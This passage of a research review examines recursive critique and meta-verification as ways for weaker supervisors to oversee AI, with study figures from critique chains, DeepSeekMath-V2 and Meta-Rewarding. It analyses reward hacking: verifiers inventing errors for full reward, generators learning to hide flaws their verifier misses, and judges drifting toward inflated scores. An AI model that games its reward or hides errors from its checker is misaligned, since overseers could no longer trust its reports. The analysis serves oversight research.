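On 122 of these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and that smaller rise could be due to chance. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right, so anyone running a critique chain should vary the order in which judges see the texts.

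This suggests that having two opinions is a weak explanation for gains well beyond the model's accuracy. But the participants were online volunteers without special expertise, and the model's score came from a vote among 20 answers, which is usually harder to beat than the average single text that Wen and colleagues used.

### Evidence and verdicts

How people and AI divide the work also matters. At Google DeepMind's request, people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a person working alone 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI decided the high-confidence cases and a majority vote of people decided the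 rest.

They then tried nine kinds of help for the people checking the unsure cases. Accuracy rose from 69.3% unaided to 73.3% when people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had selected. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better where the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, so there was no significant overall gain. Showing two sets of AI reasoning with opposite verdicts stopped the over-trust but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people ignored both.

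This is a problem for the comparative chain, where every text a judge reads contains reasoning and a final answer, the combination that made people trust the AI too much. A single-error critique that quotes a passage and says what is wrong with it is closer to plain evidence, though it still contains an accusation. Judges would probably rely on critiques less blindly if researchers hid the critics' final answers, and this would be easy to test.

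Practice also changed the results. By a later round, people's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate on the unsure cases. Jain and colleagues conclude that the kind of help people need changes as they gain skill. The Qwen experiment has no separate results for practised judges, although its participants had already worked through the human-only questions.

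It is also hard to know when to ask a person. Xu and colleagues tried the same division of work on a wider range of tasks, using GPT-5 mini's confidence to decide which questions people should answer. The gain over the model alone was only 0.4 points, too small for the study to distinguish from zero. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not identify them. On tasks about detecting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

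### Judges who share a critique

Several judges who read the same critique may agree only because they share it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading one AI-written critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers, who worked from the paper itself, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

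The authors suspect anchoring, where the critique pulled everyone's rating towards the same value. With one paper and four people, the closer agreement could easily be chance. But if the effect is real, a majority vote among people who have all read the same AI critique protects a supervisor much less than a vote among the same number of independent people would.

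## Do language models gain accuracy by critiquing their own critiques?

A chain of critiques would cost far less if one model could write the answers, criticise them and give the final verdict without human help. Wen and colleagues tried this in the first version of their paper, from February 2025, using prompts without extra training. Most of the models barely improved on their first answers. Two models improved on the questions they found hard, but testing only those questions favours the critiques.

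### One model at every level

The researchers used five sets of questions. MATH contains competition math problems. GPQA has 448 science questions, of which skilled non-experts with web access got only 34% right. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, MMLU-Pro is a broad exam with up to ten options per question, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions on reading passages.

For each question, the model wrote one C3, along with the seven answers and the extra C1s and C2s needed for majority votes at equal effort. Wen and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the scores. They chose settings that make a model vary its replies, because identical answers would give a critic nothing to compare.

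The prompts attribute the texts to people such as "Person 1" and "Reviewer 1", without indicating that the model wrote them. The model has to give an explanation and then choose one option.

The wording of the prompts may have held the critics back. The C1 prompt asks which of two people is correct, which implies that one of them is, whereas the guidelines for human participants mentioned that they could reject both answers. The C2 and C3 prompts each contain a worked example about the element with atomic number 6, in which every reviewer correctly chooses carbon. The sample verdict in the C3 example gives the reviewers' consensus as its reason. A model that imitates this will side with the majority, which the naive vote already does without any critique.

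Wen and colleagues averaged the results over all five sets and found that, in most cases, C1s, C2s and C3s brought little or no improvement over the first answers. Better prompts might have changed this, but the researchers did not compare prompts.

### Scores on the hard questions

The February paper gives detailed scores for two models, Google's Gemma2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The scores cover only hard questions, which the model answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and its last column gives the score for the best majority vote that takes the same effort as a C3.

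| Model and test | Answer | C1 | C2 | C3 | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.82 | 26.14 | 26.90 | 27.32 | 26.60 |
| Gemma, GPQA | 19.68 | 24.43 | 22.60 | 22.63 | 23.92 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 24.74 | 39.98 | 34.67 | 37.26 | 39.37 |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 22.31 | 32.95 | 32.25 | 31.79 | 32.81 |
| Gemma, BoolQ | 31.36 | 32.59 | 29.67 | 32.44 | 30.24 |
| Qwen, MATH | 31.69 | 34.56 | 35.19 | 35.89 | 34.92 |
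| Qwen, GPQA | 22.09 | 23.84 | 23.30 | 24.26 | 23.46 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 25.73 | 39.57 | 37.87 | 38.66 | 38.45 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 34.71 | 35.50 | 35.78 | 36.83 | 35.67 |
| Qwen, BoolQ | 25.98 | 27.14 | 26.53 | 28.16 | 26.12 |

Nearly all of the gain comes at C1. The C1s were more accurate than the first answers by an average of 7.0 points for Gemma and 4.1 for Qwen, and much of that difference comes from TruthfulQA. The C2s were less accurate than the C1s in seven of the ten rows. The C3s usually recovered some of the loss, but they beat the C1s in only five rows. Averaged over the table, the C3s were no more accurate than the C1s, although a C3 takes 7 units of work instead of 3.

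Qwen's results are the strongest evidence for the higher levels of critique. Its accuracy on MATH rose at every level, and its C3s scored higher than the best vote on all five tests, by about one point on average. The largest lead was 2.04 points, on BoolQ. The published BoolQ percentages are consistent with a set of 49 questions and ten C3 verdicts on each, which would make the lead 10 verdicts out of 490. Wen and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores. Gemma's C3s scored lower than the best vote on three of the five tests.

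Wen and colleagues think the two models differ mainly in how well they can tell a right text from a wrong one when they read both, an ability that also affects whether errors spread up a chain of critiques.

### How the choice of questions helps the critiques

Testing only hard questions hides any harm that critiques do on easy ones. Suppose a test has 70 easy questions, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and 30 hard ones, which it gets right 25% of the time. Critiques raise its accuracy on the hard questions to 33% but lower it on the easy ones to 86%, because the critic sometimes rejects a right answer. Overall accuracy falls from 70.5% to 70.1%, even though accuracy on the hard questions rises by eight points. Something like this may explain why critiques helped on the hard questions but hardly at all overall.

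On questions that a model usually gets wrong, even random guessing can raise accuracy. Qwen's first answers to the hard BoolQ questions were right 26% of the time. These are yes-or-no questions, so a critic that guessed at random would have gained 24 points. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, higher than every GPQA score in the table.

The filter also weakens the majority vote. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 30% chance of being right, a vote of seven independent answers is right only 13% of the time. At 80% accuracy the vote would be right 97% of the time, but the filter removes such questions. On GPQA, for example, Gemma scores 16.24% with a vote of seven answers and 19.68% with a single answer. So if C3 beats the vote here, it does so on the questions where voting works worst.

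Luck could also bias the results. Some questions may count as hard only because the model happened to answer them badly, so any new attempt would tend to look like an improvement. This effect is probably small, since the published averages appear to include all 70 of the model's answers to each question.

Comparisons between critique levels are fairer because the filter depends only on the first answers. The finding that C2s usually failed to beat C1s is therefore more informative than the finding that C1s beat answers. The researchers could settle most of these doubts by reporting scores for all the questions, how often critics corrected a wrong answer, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

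### Another set of model-written chains

The experiment in which people judged a model provides a second test, because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers, C1s and C2s that people read. For this experiment, Wen and colleagues removed the questions that the models always got right and those they always got wrong, so the filter treated the easiest and hardest questions alike.

Averaged over the two models and the two exams, accuracy rose by similar amounts at each level, from 56.8% for the answers to 59.2% for the C1s and 61.9% for the C2s. But most of the gain came from the 7B model, whose C2s were on average 8.6 points more accurate than its answers, compared with 1.6 points for the 72B model.

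This is better evidence for C2s than the table of hard questions, but it is still weak because the exams were small and there are no majority votes to compare with. The larger model gained little, which is also a reason to doubt that prompting alone would help more capable models much.

### A smaller model as the supervisor

Recursive self-critiquing is supposed to help a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system, which a model judging itself cannot test. Wen and colleagues added an experiment on this to the May 2025 version of their paper, where the tests of models judging themselves moved to an appendix. (The fourth version is inconsistent. The preprint server's January 2026 listing has a new abstract, but the stored file has the February abstract and lacks the new experiment. This could be a filing mistake, so it does not show that the researchers withdrew the result.)

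The critic, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, judged work by other Qwen2.5 models, some stronger than itself and some weaker. Wen and colleagues used its choices to train a reward model based on Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which then picked the best of several answers from the supervised model, a method called best-of-N selection.

Best-of-N selection can only choose among answers that the supervised model writes. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and writes four independent answers. A reward model that picks at random will be right 40% of the time, and a perfect one will be right 87% of the time, because all four answers are wrong the other 13% of the time.

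Wen and colleagues report their results as "performance recovered", a relative score. Adding levels of critique helped when the supervised model was stronger than the 7B critic and hurt when the critic was stronger.

Their theory predicts this pattern. A weak critic may be unable to compare two strong answers but able to compare critiques that identify the important steps. A strong critic can compare the answers directly, so each extra level mostly gives it another chance to make a mistake. This is the most encouraging of the model-only results for oversight.

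The size of the benefit is less clear, because the paper shows the scores only in plots and readers cannot tell from a relative score how many more questions the supervised model got right. The result also depends on one critic and one family of models.

The reward model also makes the results harder to interpret. It learns from many labels, so it can average out a critic's random mistakes, but it will learn any mistake the critic makes consistently. Extra levels of critique might therefore have helped by making the labels less noisy, by correcting consistent errors, or both. Only correcting consistent errors would show that the critic had become better at judging things it had misunderstood.

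Best-of-N selection also doesn't train the supervised model, so the model can't learn which bad answers the reward model scores highly. In RLHF, a model can learn to score well without doing the task well, a familiar problem called reward hacking. Wen and colleagues accept that recursive critique would not eliminate reward hacking.

### What a model cannot find in its own work

When different people write the answers and the critiques, a critic may know something the answerers do not. A chain that uses one model at every level lacks this advantage. If the model wrongly adds 20% to a discounted price to find the original price, it may answer 96 to the shirt question, approve 96 in its C1s and approve those C1s in its C2s.

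*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to improve models through written feedback, identifies this circularity as the main difficulty with self-critique. It reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, especially among smaller models, and that a model's own feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. Researchers have had better results with separately trained critics than with self-critique, and the survey concludes that feedback quality is the main bottleneck.

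Self-critique should help more with slips than with missing knowledge, because a model that miscalculates once may calculate correctly the next time. Qwen's scores partly fit this, rising steadily on MATH but only slightly on GPQA, which requires specialist knowledge. The large gains on TruthfulQA fit only if the models had often learned the correct answer but repeated a misconception, and then identified the mistake when given an explanation of it.

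Asking a model to check itself while it works has not helped much either. *ReFlect* (2026) describes a pilot study of 360 runs on six kinds of task, including fixing software bugs, answering questions about research papers and solving competition math problems. The models either answered directly, alternated between reasoning and actions, or alternated in the same way but stopped every three steps to go through a checklist of five points, such as what they were assuming and whether their work was consistent.

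The checklist made the models' work longer and more structured, but their answers were no better. With only 120 runs per method, the study could easily have missed a true gain of five percentage points. It tested Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which date from 2024, as do Gemma2 and the other Qwen2.5 models in these experiments.

### Models that reason before they answer

Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, and they often check or revise it along the way. A single answer from one of these models may therefore already contain several rounds of self-critique, so a C1 may have less to add.

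*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that models' built-in ability to criticise themselves is real but weak. Many apparent moments of insight are redundant or illusory, and some models fall into loops of self-doubt that make their answers worse. The ability to notice errors seems to depend partly on a pattern in the model's internal activity. Strengthening this pattern helped the model recognise errors and give more accurate final answers, while suppressing it made the model do worse. This suggests that prompting does not bring out all of a model's ability to criticise itself.

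The same paper gives an example in which a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 made an error in its written reasoning, corrected it without writing the correction down, and gave the right answer. A critic could correctly point out the error and a C2 judge could correctly confirm it, but rejecting the answer for that reason would be a mistake.

*Double-Checker* (2025) tests whether reasoning models really assess their earlier solutions when asked to. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, the model is prompted to critique each step, conclude whether the solution is right or wrong, and revise it if it is wrong. The model writes one C1 and then a new answer, so this study also leaves out any judgment of the critique itself.

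*AudioRSI* (2026) uses "recursive self-critique" to mean a way of training models to reason about audio. The recursion appears to be in the training, where the model helps judge its own improving answers. Adding a self-critique reward to the reward for correct final answers worked better than rewarding correct answers alone or adding a fixed judge. With eight answers per question, the method needs 56 critic passes, the number of ordered pairs among the answers. *AudioRSI* does not report how much this lengthens training.

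None of these studies of reasoning models goes beyond C1. The closest test of a C2 is the single-error check by Nie and colleagues, in which gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from 2025, judged its own critiques and did better than when it voted on whole solutions. But others had written the solutions, the model saw one alleged error at a time, and there was no C3. The C2 and C3 scores for comparative chains come from models that reasoning models have since overtaken, so they are a poor guide to how much current models would gain.

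## What changes when models are trained to check critiques?

Wen and colleagues only prompted their models to judge critiques, which doesn't make the models better at judging. Training might improve this skill, but only if the reward depends on a critique's reasons as well as its verdict. In November 2025, Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek designed such a reward for DeepSeekMath-V2, their model for mathematical proofs. Their verifier writes a critique of a proof (C1), and their meta-verifier writes a critique of that critique (C2).

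### The right score for a false reason

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample on the verifier's scale of 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the verifier with reinforcement learning. The verifier's reward was the product of two numbers. R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if it does not. R_score measures how close the verifier's score s′ is to the expert's score s:

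R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward ignores the content of the analysis. Suppose a proof concludes that a shirt costing 80 after a 20% discount originally cost 96, which deserves a 0. If the verifier gives it a 0 but objects that 80 × 1.2 is not 96, it earns the full reward even though 80 × 1.2 is 96. The verifier can invent errors without losing reward as long as the proofs it rejects are flawed.

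To close this gap, mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, again as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier's grade, R_meta, then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The meta-verifier gives 0 if none of the alleged errors holds up, 0.5 if some do, and normally 1 if all do. The table shows what the verifier earns for different reports, assuming the layout is correct.

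| Expert's score | Verifier's score and report | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, with the real flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, with one real and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0, with only an invented flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, with no flaws | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with only an invented flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, with no flaws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The meta-verifier's prompt requires it to accept as reasonable any analysis that reports no errors, even when the proof contains obvious ones. A verifier that passes a fatally flawed proof therefore gets an R_meta of 1. This means the meta-verifier doesn't have to search the proof for flaws, but only R_score penalizes the verifier for missing one.

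The last two rows show a side effect on proofs with only a minor flaw. If the verifier cannot find the flaw, it gets a reward of 0.5 for calling the proof perfect and 0 for guessing wrongly. Reporting a suspected flaw has a higher expected reward than staying silent only if the suspicion is more likely right than wrong. The new factor discourages false alarms, but on these proofs it also discourages correct objections that the verifier is unsure about.

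The grades are also coarse. An analysis with nine real errors and one invented error gets the same 0.5 as an analysis with one real error and nine invented ones. A verifier that has already found a real error therefore risks half its reward by adding a doubtful one.

### Rewarding the author for admitting mistakes

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof generator, the model that learns from the verifier's scores, to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the generator's self-analysis part of its reward:

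R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-analysis, and it has the same form as the verifier's own reward:

R_Z = R_score × R_meta

Here R_score compares the score that the generator gives its own proof with the score that the verifier gives it.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
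| 1 | Calls the proof complete | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Reports the real flaw and gives 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Calls the proof complete | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | Reports the real flaw and gives 0 | 0.00 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | Calls the proof complete | 0 |

For any given proof, the generator gets a higher reward for an accurate self-analysis than for a false claim of success. The reward weights also stop it from scoring well by writing bad proofs and admitting their flaws, because an honest assessment of a worthless proof gets less than half the reward of an overstated assessment of a partly correct one. The generator's best strategy is to find and fix flaws before finishing.

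But the generator is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier, which matches honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the generator detects a fatal flaw that the verifier misses. If it reports the flaw and gives itself a 0, its reward is 0.76. If it doesn't report the flaw, its reward is 1. Training can therefore teach the generator to report the mistakes its verifier can detect and hide the rest.

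### Labeling proofs without people

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training examples with correct scores. At first, mathematicians scored the new proofs with the help of several analyses from the verifier. Automatic labeling later took over this work. The verifier writes n analyses of a proof, and an analysis that reports a problem counts as valid if most of m separate checks by the meta-verifier confirm it. The lowest score in the batch becomes the label only if at least k valid analyses give that score.

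Shao and colleagues do not report the values of n, m and k. The example below uses four analyses, three checks of each, and a threshold of two confirmations.

| Proof | Scores in the four analyses | Checks confirming each reported problem | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 of 3, 2 of 3, 1 of 3 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 2 of 3, 3 of 3 | None |
| C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | No problems to check | 1 |

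Proof A has two valid analyses with the lowest score, so its label is 0. Proof B has only one, which is too few for a 0, but it cannot get a 1 either because the meta-verifier has confirmed that something is wrong with the proof.

The benefit comes from flaws that the verifier finds only some of the time. Suppose one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a fatal flaw. With 16 independent analyses, the chance that at least two find it is about 97%. If the meta-verifier confirms their findings, the proof gets the right label, and the verifier can learn to find such flaws in one analysis instead of many.

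A label of 1 is less reliable than a label of 0, because it means only that no problem was confirmed. If one analysis in ten finds a flaw, four analyses all miss it 66% of the time, while 64 analyses almost never do. But if the verifier cannot identify why a step fails, more analyses will not help. In the case of Proof C, if the one analysis that objected was right, the meta-verifier's mistake also creates a training example that teaches the verifier not to object.

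Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures. The most useful figure would be how often experts found an error in a proof labeled 1.

### How good is the evidence?

Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. If both results are right, the training improved the reasons the verifier gave without changing the accuracy of its verdicts, as intended.

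The weakness is that the meta-verifier graded the quality after its grades had been part of the reward. The verifier may have learned to write sounder analyses, or only analyses that this meta-verifier accepts. Experts had already graded analyses by hand to train the meta-verifier, so they could have tested which explanation was right by blindly grading a sample from before and after the change.

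An analysis that alleges no errors gets an R_meta of 1, so the verifier could have raised its average by reporting fewer problems. The stable score accuracy rules out this way of cheating, because passing many flawed proofs would have moved the verifier's scores away from the experts' scores.

Experts' grades for the finished proofs are stronger evidence. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in total, before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, using analyses that reported problems. The proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 analyses. When the system did not fully solve a problem, the generator typically identified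 the real faults in its own proof. A verifier that overlooked errors or freely invented them would not have produced this pattern.

These results support the system as a whole. Shao and colleagues do not report how the same system performs without the meta-verifier, so the size of any contribution from meta-verification is unknown. Any such contribution came through training, because the search has no step in which a model checks the analyses.

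### Checking a report against an expert's notes

The DeepSeek meta-verifier is given the problem, the proof and the analysis, and must determine whether an alleged error is real. This is much easier when the model also has a list of the real errors. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a check with such a list in *AdvancedMathBench* to measure how often models reject proofs for the right reasons.

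Experts examined 888 university-level proofs written by models and recorded where each one first fails, why it fails, and which earlier mistakes are minor. One of the proofs argues that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Its fatal error is in the final step, which assumes that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step contains a harmless slip about the sign of the curvature. A verifier that rejects the proof because of the sign slip gives the right verdict but has not found the fatal error.

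Kong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare each verifier's report with the experts' notes. On an invalid proof, a report scores 1 if it finds all the relevant errors and 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few false alarms. It scores 0.5 if it rejects the proof without finding the fatal error, and 0 if it accepts the proof. Across 11 models, the average true rejection rate was 12.3 percentage points lower when the scoring counted reasons as well as verdicts. The rate for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

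They take the drop to mean that models sometimes reach the right verdict with an incorrect or incomplete explanation. The figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because a report loses marks for missing a minor error even if it finds the fatal one, and keeps half its marks if it misses the fatal one. But it shows that scoring verifiers only on their verdicts makes them look better than they are, which is the loophole Shao and colleagues were trying to close.

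gpt-oss-120b was reliable at comparing reports with expert notes. In a human check, experts agreed with its assessments 96.7% of the time. When it judged these proofs without the notes, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. The two percentages measure different things, but a model can clearly check a report against expert notes well even if it judges proofs poorly, because the notes contain most of the knowledge needed for the check.

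Experts can also overlook errors, as Nie and colleagues found when they rechecked a different set of annotated proofs. Under the instructions that gpt-oss-120b followed, a reported error that the experts did not record counts as a false alarm even if it is real, so a verifier better than the experts would lose marks for catching errors they missed.

Kong and colleagues also tested whether rewarding good reasons produces better verdicts. They trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter verifier on its verdicts alone and another on how well its reports matched the experts' notes. On 94 proofs held back from training, the true rejection rate was 67.3% with rewards for verdicts and 72.1% with rewards for reasons. The false rejection rates were similar, at 34.5% and 33.9%.

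This gain is small, equal to fewer than five proofs, but it is cleaner evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 because expert verdicts decided the score without the meta-verifier. Better data had a larger effect. Experts' annotations contained far more invalid proofs than valid ones, which made the verifier too strict. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples cut its false rejection rate from 43.2% to 18.6%, while its true rejection rate fell by less than three points.

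Their analysis of GPT-5.5's mistakes suggests where a meta-verifier could help most. The model wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. A second check on how serious each alleged error is could have prevented many of these rejections. The model also accepted 112 invalid proofs, but this check would not help with those because there are no alleged errors to examine.

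### Replacing the checker with a rule

When the verifier can point to an error, a simple calculation may replace the meta-verifier. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether an image matches its description and, if not, to show what is wrong. They compared two kinds of explanation. In one, the verifier described the error in words, and a small language model judged whether this meant the same as a reference description. In the other, the verifier drew a box around the error, and the reward was the overlap between this box and a reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

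Boxes and written explanations did about equally well on a test of visual checking, although the abstract states that boxes outperform written explanations. One model scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with words, and the other scored 0.671 and 0.670. With boxes, calculating the reward took about a thousandth of the time, and each training step was about a fifth shorter. Scoring boxes by a rule also prevents a persuasive description from affecting the reward, but it works only for faults that have a place in the image.

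Zhang and colleagues found a problem with multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasons, as DeepSeek also does. If the verifier wrongly accepts a faulty image, the product is zero, so a verifier that spots only 60% of the faulty images learns nothing about locating the faults in the other 40%. They therefore copied the faulty images into a separate task in which the model only had to locate the fault.

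Separating the exercises raised the scores from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680. The argument for the change is sound, but gains of less than 0.01 do not justify the phrase "substantially outperforms" in the abstract. The scores before training were 0.650 and 0.654, so the total improvement was also small. The main results include no model that received the same extra training with rewards for verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding reasons.

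### Checking without a reference answer

Both methods depend on someone having already found the errors. Otherwise, the checker has to judge each alleged error by comparing it with the work itself.

A checker can still learn from references and later work without them. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from experts' grades and then judged new analyses on its own. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) uses a similar check to train models to follow written rules, such as citing a source for every factual claim. Where the rules require judgment, a trained verifier lists the problems in an output. A meta-verifier then checks each alleged problem separately against the output and discards any it isn't confident enough about. Ball uses the same three-factor reward as Shao and colleagues.

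He reports that verifiers invented problems 19% of the time without the meta-verifier and 4% of the time with it. These figures are weak evidence because he gives no dataset and doesn't say who decided which problems were invented. They also don't show how many real problems the meta-verifier removed. If a verifier lists 81 real problems and 19 invented ones, a filter can get the invented share down to 4% by removing nearly all the invented ones, whether it keeps nearly all the real ones or discards half of them. Discarding half would make the verifier much less useful.

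Training a judge on judgments of its judgments predates these systems. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University, used a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as actor, judge and meta-judge. The actor wrote seven answers to each prompt, and the judge scored each answer 11 times on a five-point scale. The meta-judge then took the answer whose scores varied most and compared the judgments of that answer in pairs. The researchers trained the model's judging on the best and worst judgments and its answering on the best and worst answers. This loop used no human labels, though the model had first learned to judge from human-ranked answers.

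Over four rounds of training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A model trained the same way without a meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about four points of the improvement. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, the scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, and each had a margin of error of about two points.

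The judge improved little. On 170 pairs of answers where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% to 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. The meta-judge also increasingly favored judgments that gave higher scores, choosing the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, the share of cases in which it chose the one it read first rose from 48% to 88%.

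These habits affected the judge's training. If one judgment gives an answer 3 points and another gives it 5, a meta-judge that nearly always picks the 5 trains the judge to give higher scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and trained only the actor in the last two.

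DeepSeek's reward guards against this drift because R_score compares the verifier's score with an expert's. A verifier that became too generous would lose reward on every flawed proof that an expert had scored, however the meta-verifier rated its analysis. This safeguard is weaker for proofs that the verifier and meta-verifier labeled themselves, which replaced new expert-scored proofs in the last two rounds.

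*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this kind of work and describes it as sparse and at an early stage. It defines a meta-judge as a model that evaluates another judge's scores, reasons or critiques, and finds no standard way of turning several judgments into a decision. Some systems average the scores, some take a vote, and some have models discuss the case until they agree. In others, the meta-judge picks the best existing judgment or writes a new one. The survey attributes the rise from 22.9% to 39.4% to Meta-Rewarding but omits that the model reached 35.5% without a meta-judge.

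The survey also includes a study of bias, which found that meta-judges were about as consistent as single judges and only modestly less affected by the order of the texts. This is a reason to doubt that a second model removes the first one's faults, and Silva and colleagues list shared biases as an open problem, along with cost and sensitivity to the wording of prompts. They report larger gains when the meta-judge may discard judgments. In one system, several models rated each judgment and the system kept only those rated above a threshold, which improved precision by more than 15%. A supervisor would still have to decide the cases in which the system discarded every judgment, which are likely to be the hard ones.

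## Do errors shrink or compound as levels are added?

When a critic makes a mistake, the judge at the next level can correct it, repeat it or add another. Wen and colleagues measured how often two of their models did each by grouping verdicts by whether the two texts under review were right. The models almost never recovered when both texts were wrong, and when only one was right, they chose the right one about half the time.

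### Right and wrong inputs

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts at each level.

| Judge | Both texts right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, C1 | 98.4 | 55.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, C2 | 97.1 | 55.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, C3 | 98.9 | 52.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, C1 | 64.3 | 42.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, C2 | 89.8 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, C3 | 92.8 | 51.1 | 2.7 |

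These figures come only from the filtered set of hard questions. The model's usual answer to such a question is often wrong, so the middle column is probably lower than it would be on the full tests.

Qwen nearly always kept the right answer when both texts gave it, but when only one text was right, it did little better than chance at choosing between them. Gemma's C1s were more independent but no better, because they abandoned 36% of the answers that both texts had right. By C3, Gemma also mostly followed its inputs.

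Gemma's tendency to disagree helps explain why critiques improved its score on hard questions but did little overall. When both answers are usually wrong, rejecting both rarely discards a right answer and sometimes leads to one. If Gemma's C1 rates held on every question and the two answers were independent, a C1 would raise accuracy only on questions where the answers are right less than about 30% of the time. Where they are right 80% of the time, it would lower accuracy to 55%. Gemma would surely reject fewer right answers on easy questions, so the real loss would be smaller.

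### The gain per level

A simple model shows when corrections outweigh new mistakes. It is an illustration, and real judges break some of its assumptions.

Let p be the accuracy of the texts at one level, and r the correlation between the errors of the two texts that the judge reads. If r is 0, a mistake in one text tells you nothing about the other. If r is 1, the two are always wrong on the same questions. Let b be the chance that the judge picks the right text when only one is right. Both texts are right on a share of the questions equal to

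p² + r p(1 − p)

and exactly one is right on a share equal to

2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

Assume that the judge always keeps an answer that both texts have right and never recovers when neither is right. The judge then gets every question where both texts are right, plus a fraction b of those where one is. Subtracting p from this total gives the change in accuracy:

gain = p(1 − p)(1 − r)(2b − 1)

If a level compares two verdicts from the level below, it can keep their shared verdict when they agree and pick one when they disagree. When each verdict is correct 60% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.2, picking the correct one in 70% of disagreements raises accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. Picking the correct one in only 40% of disagreements lowers accuracy by 3.8 points. Errors shrink only if the level picks the correct verdict in more than half of disagreements.

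Errors that both texts share never shrink, whatever the value of b. In this example, both texts are wrong on about 21% of the questions, so a chain that starts from these two answers cannot exceed about 79% accuracy, however many levels it has.

A b above one half is also not enough to beat a majority vote at equal effort. Suppose a question has two options, and the judge settles a disagreement by answering the question unaided and siding with whichever text matches. C1 then always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of three answers, for the same amount of work. Reading the critics' reasons helps only if it raises b above the judge's unaided accuracy on the disputed questions.

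### What people's math scores imply

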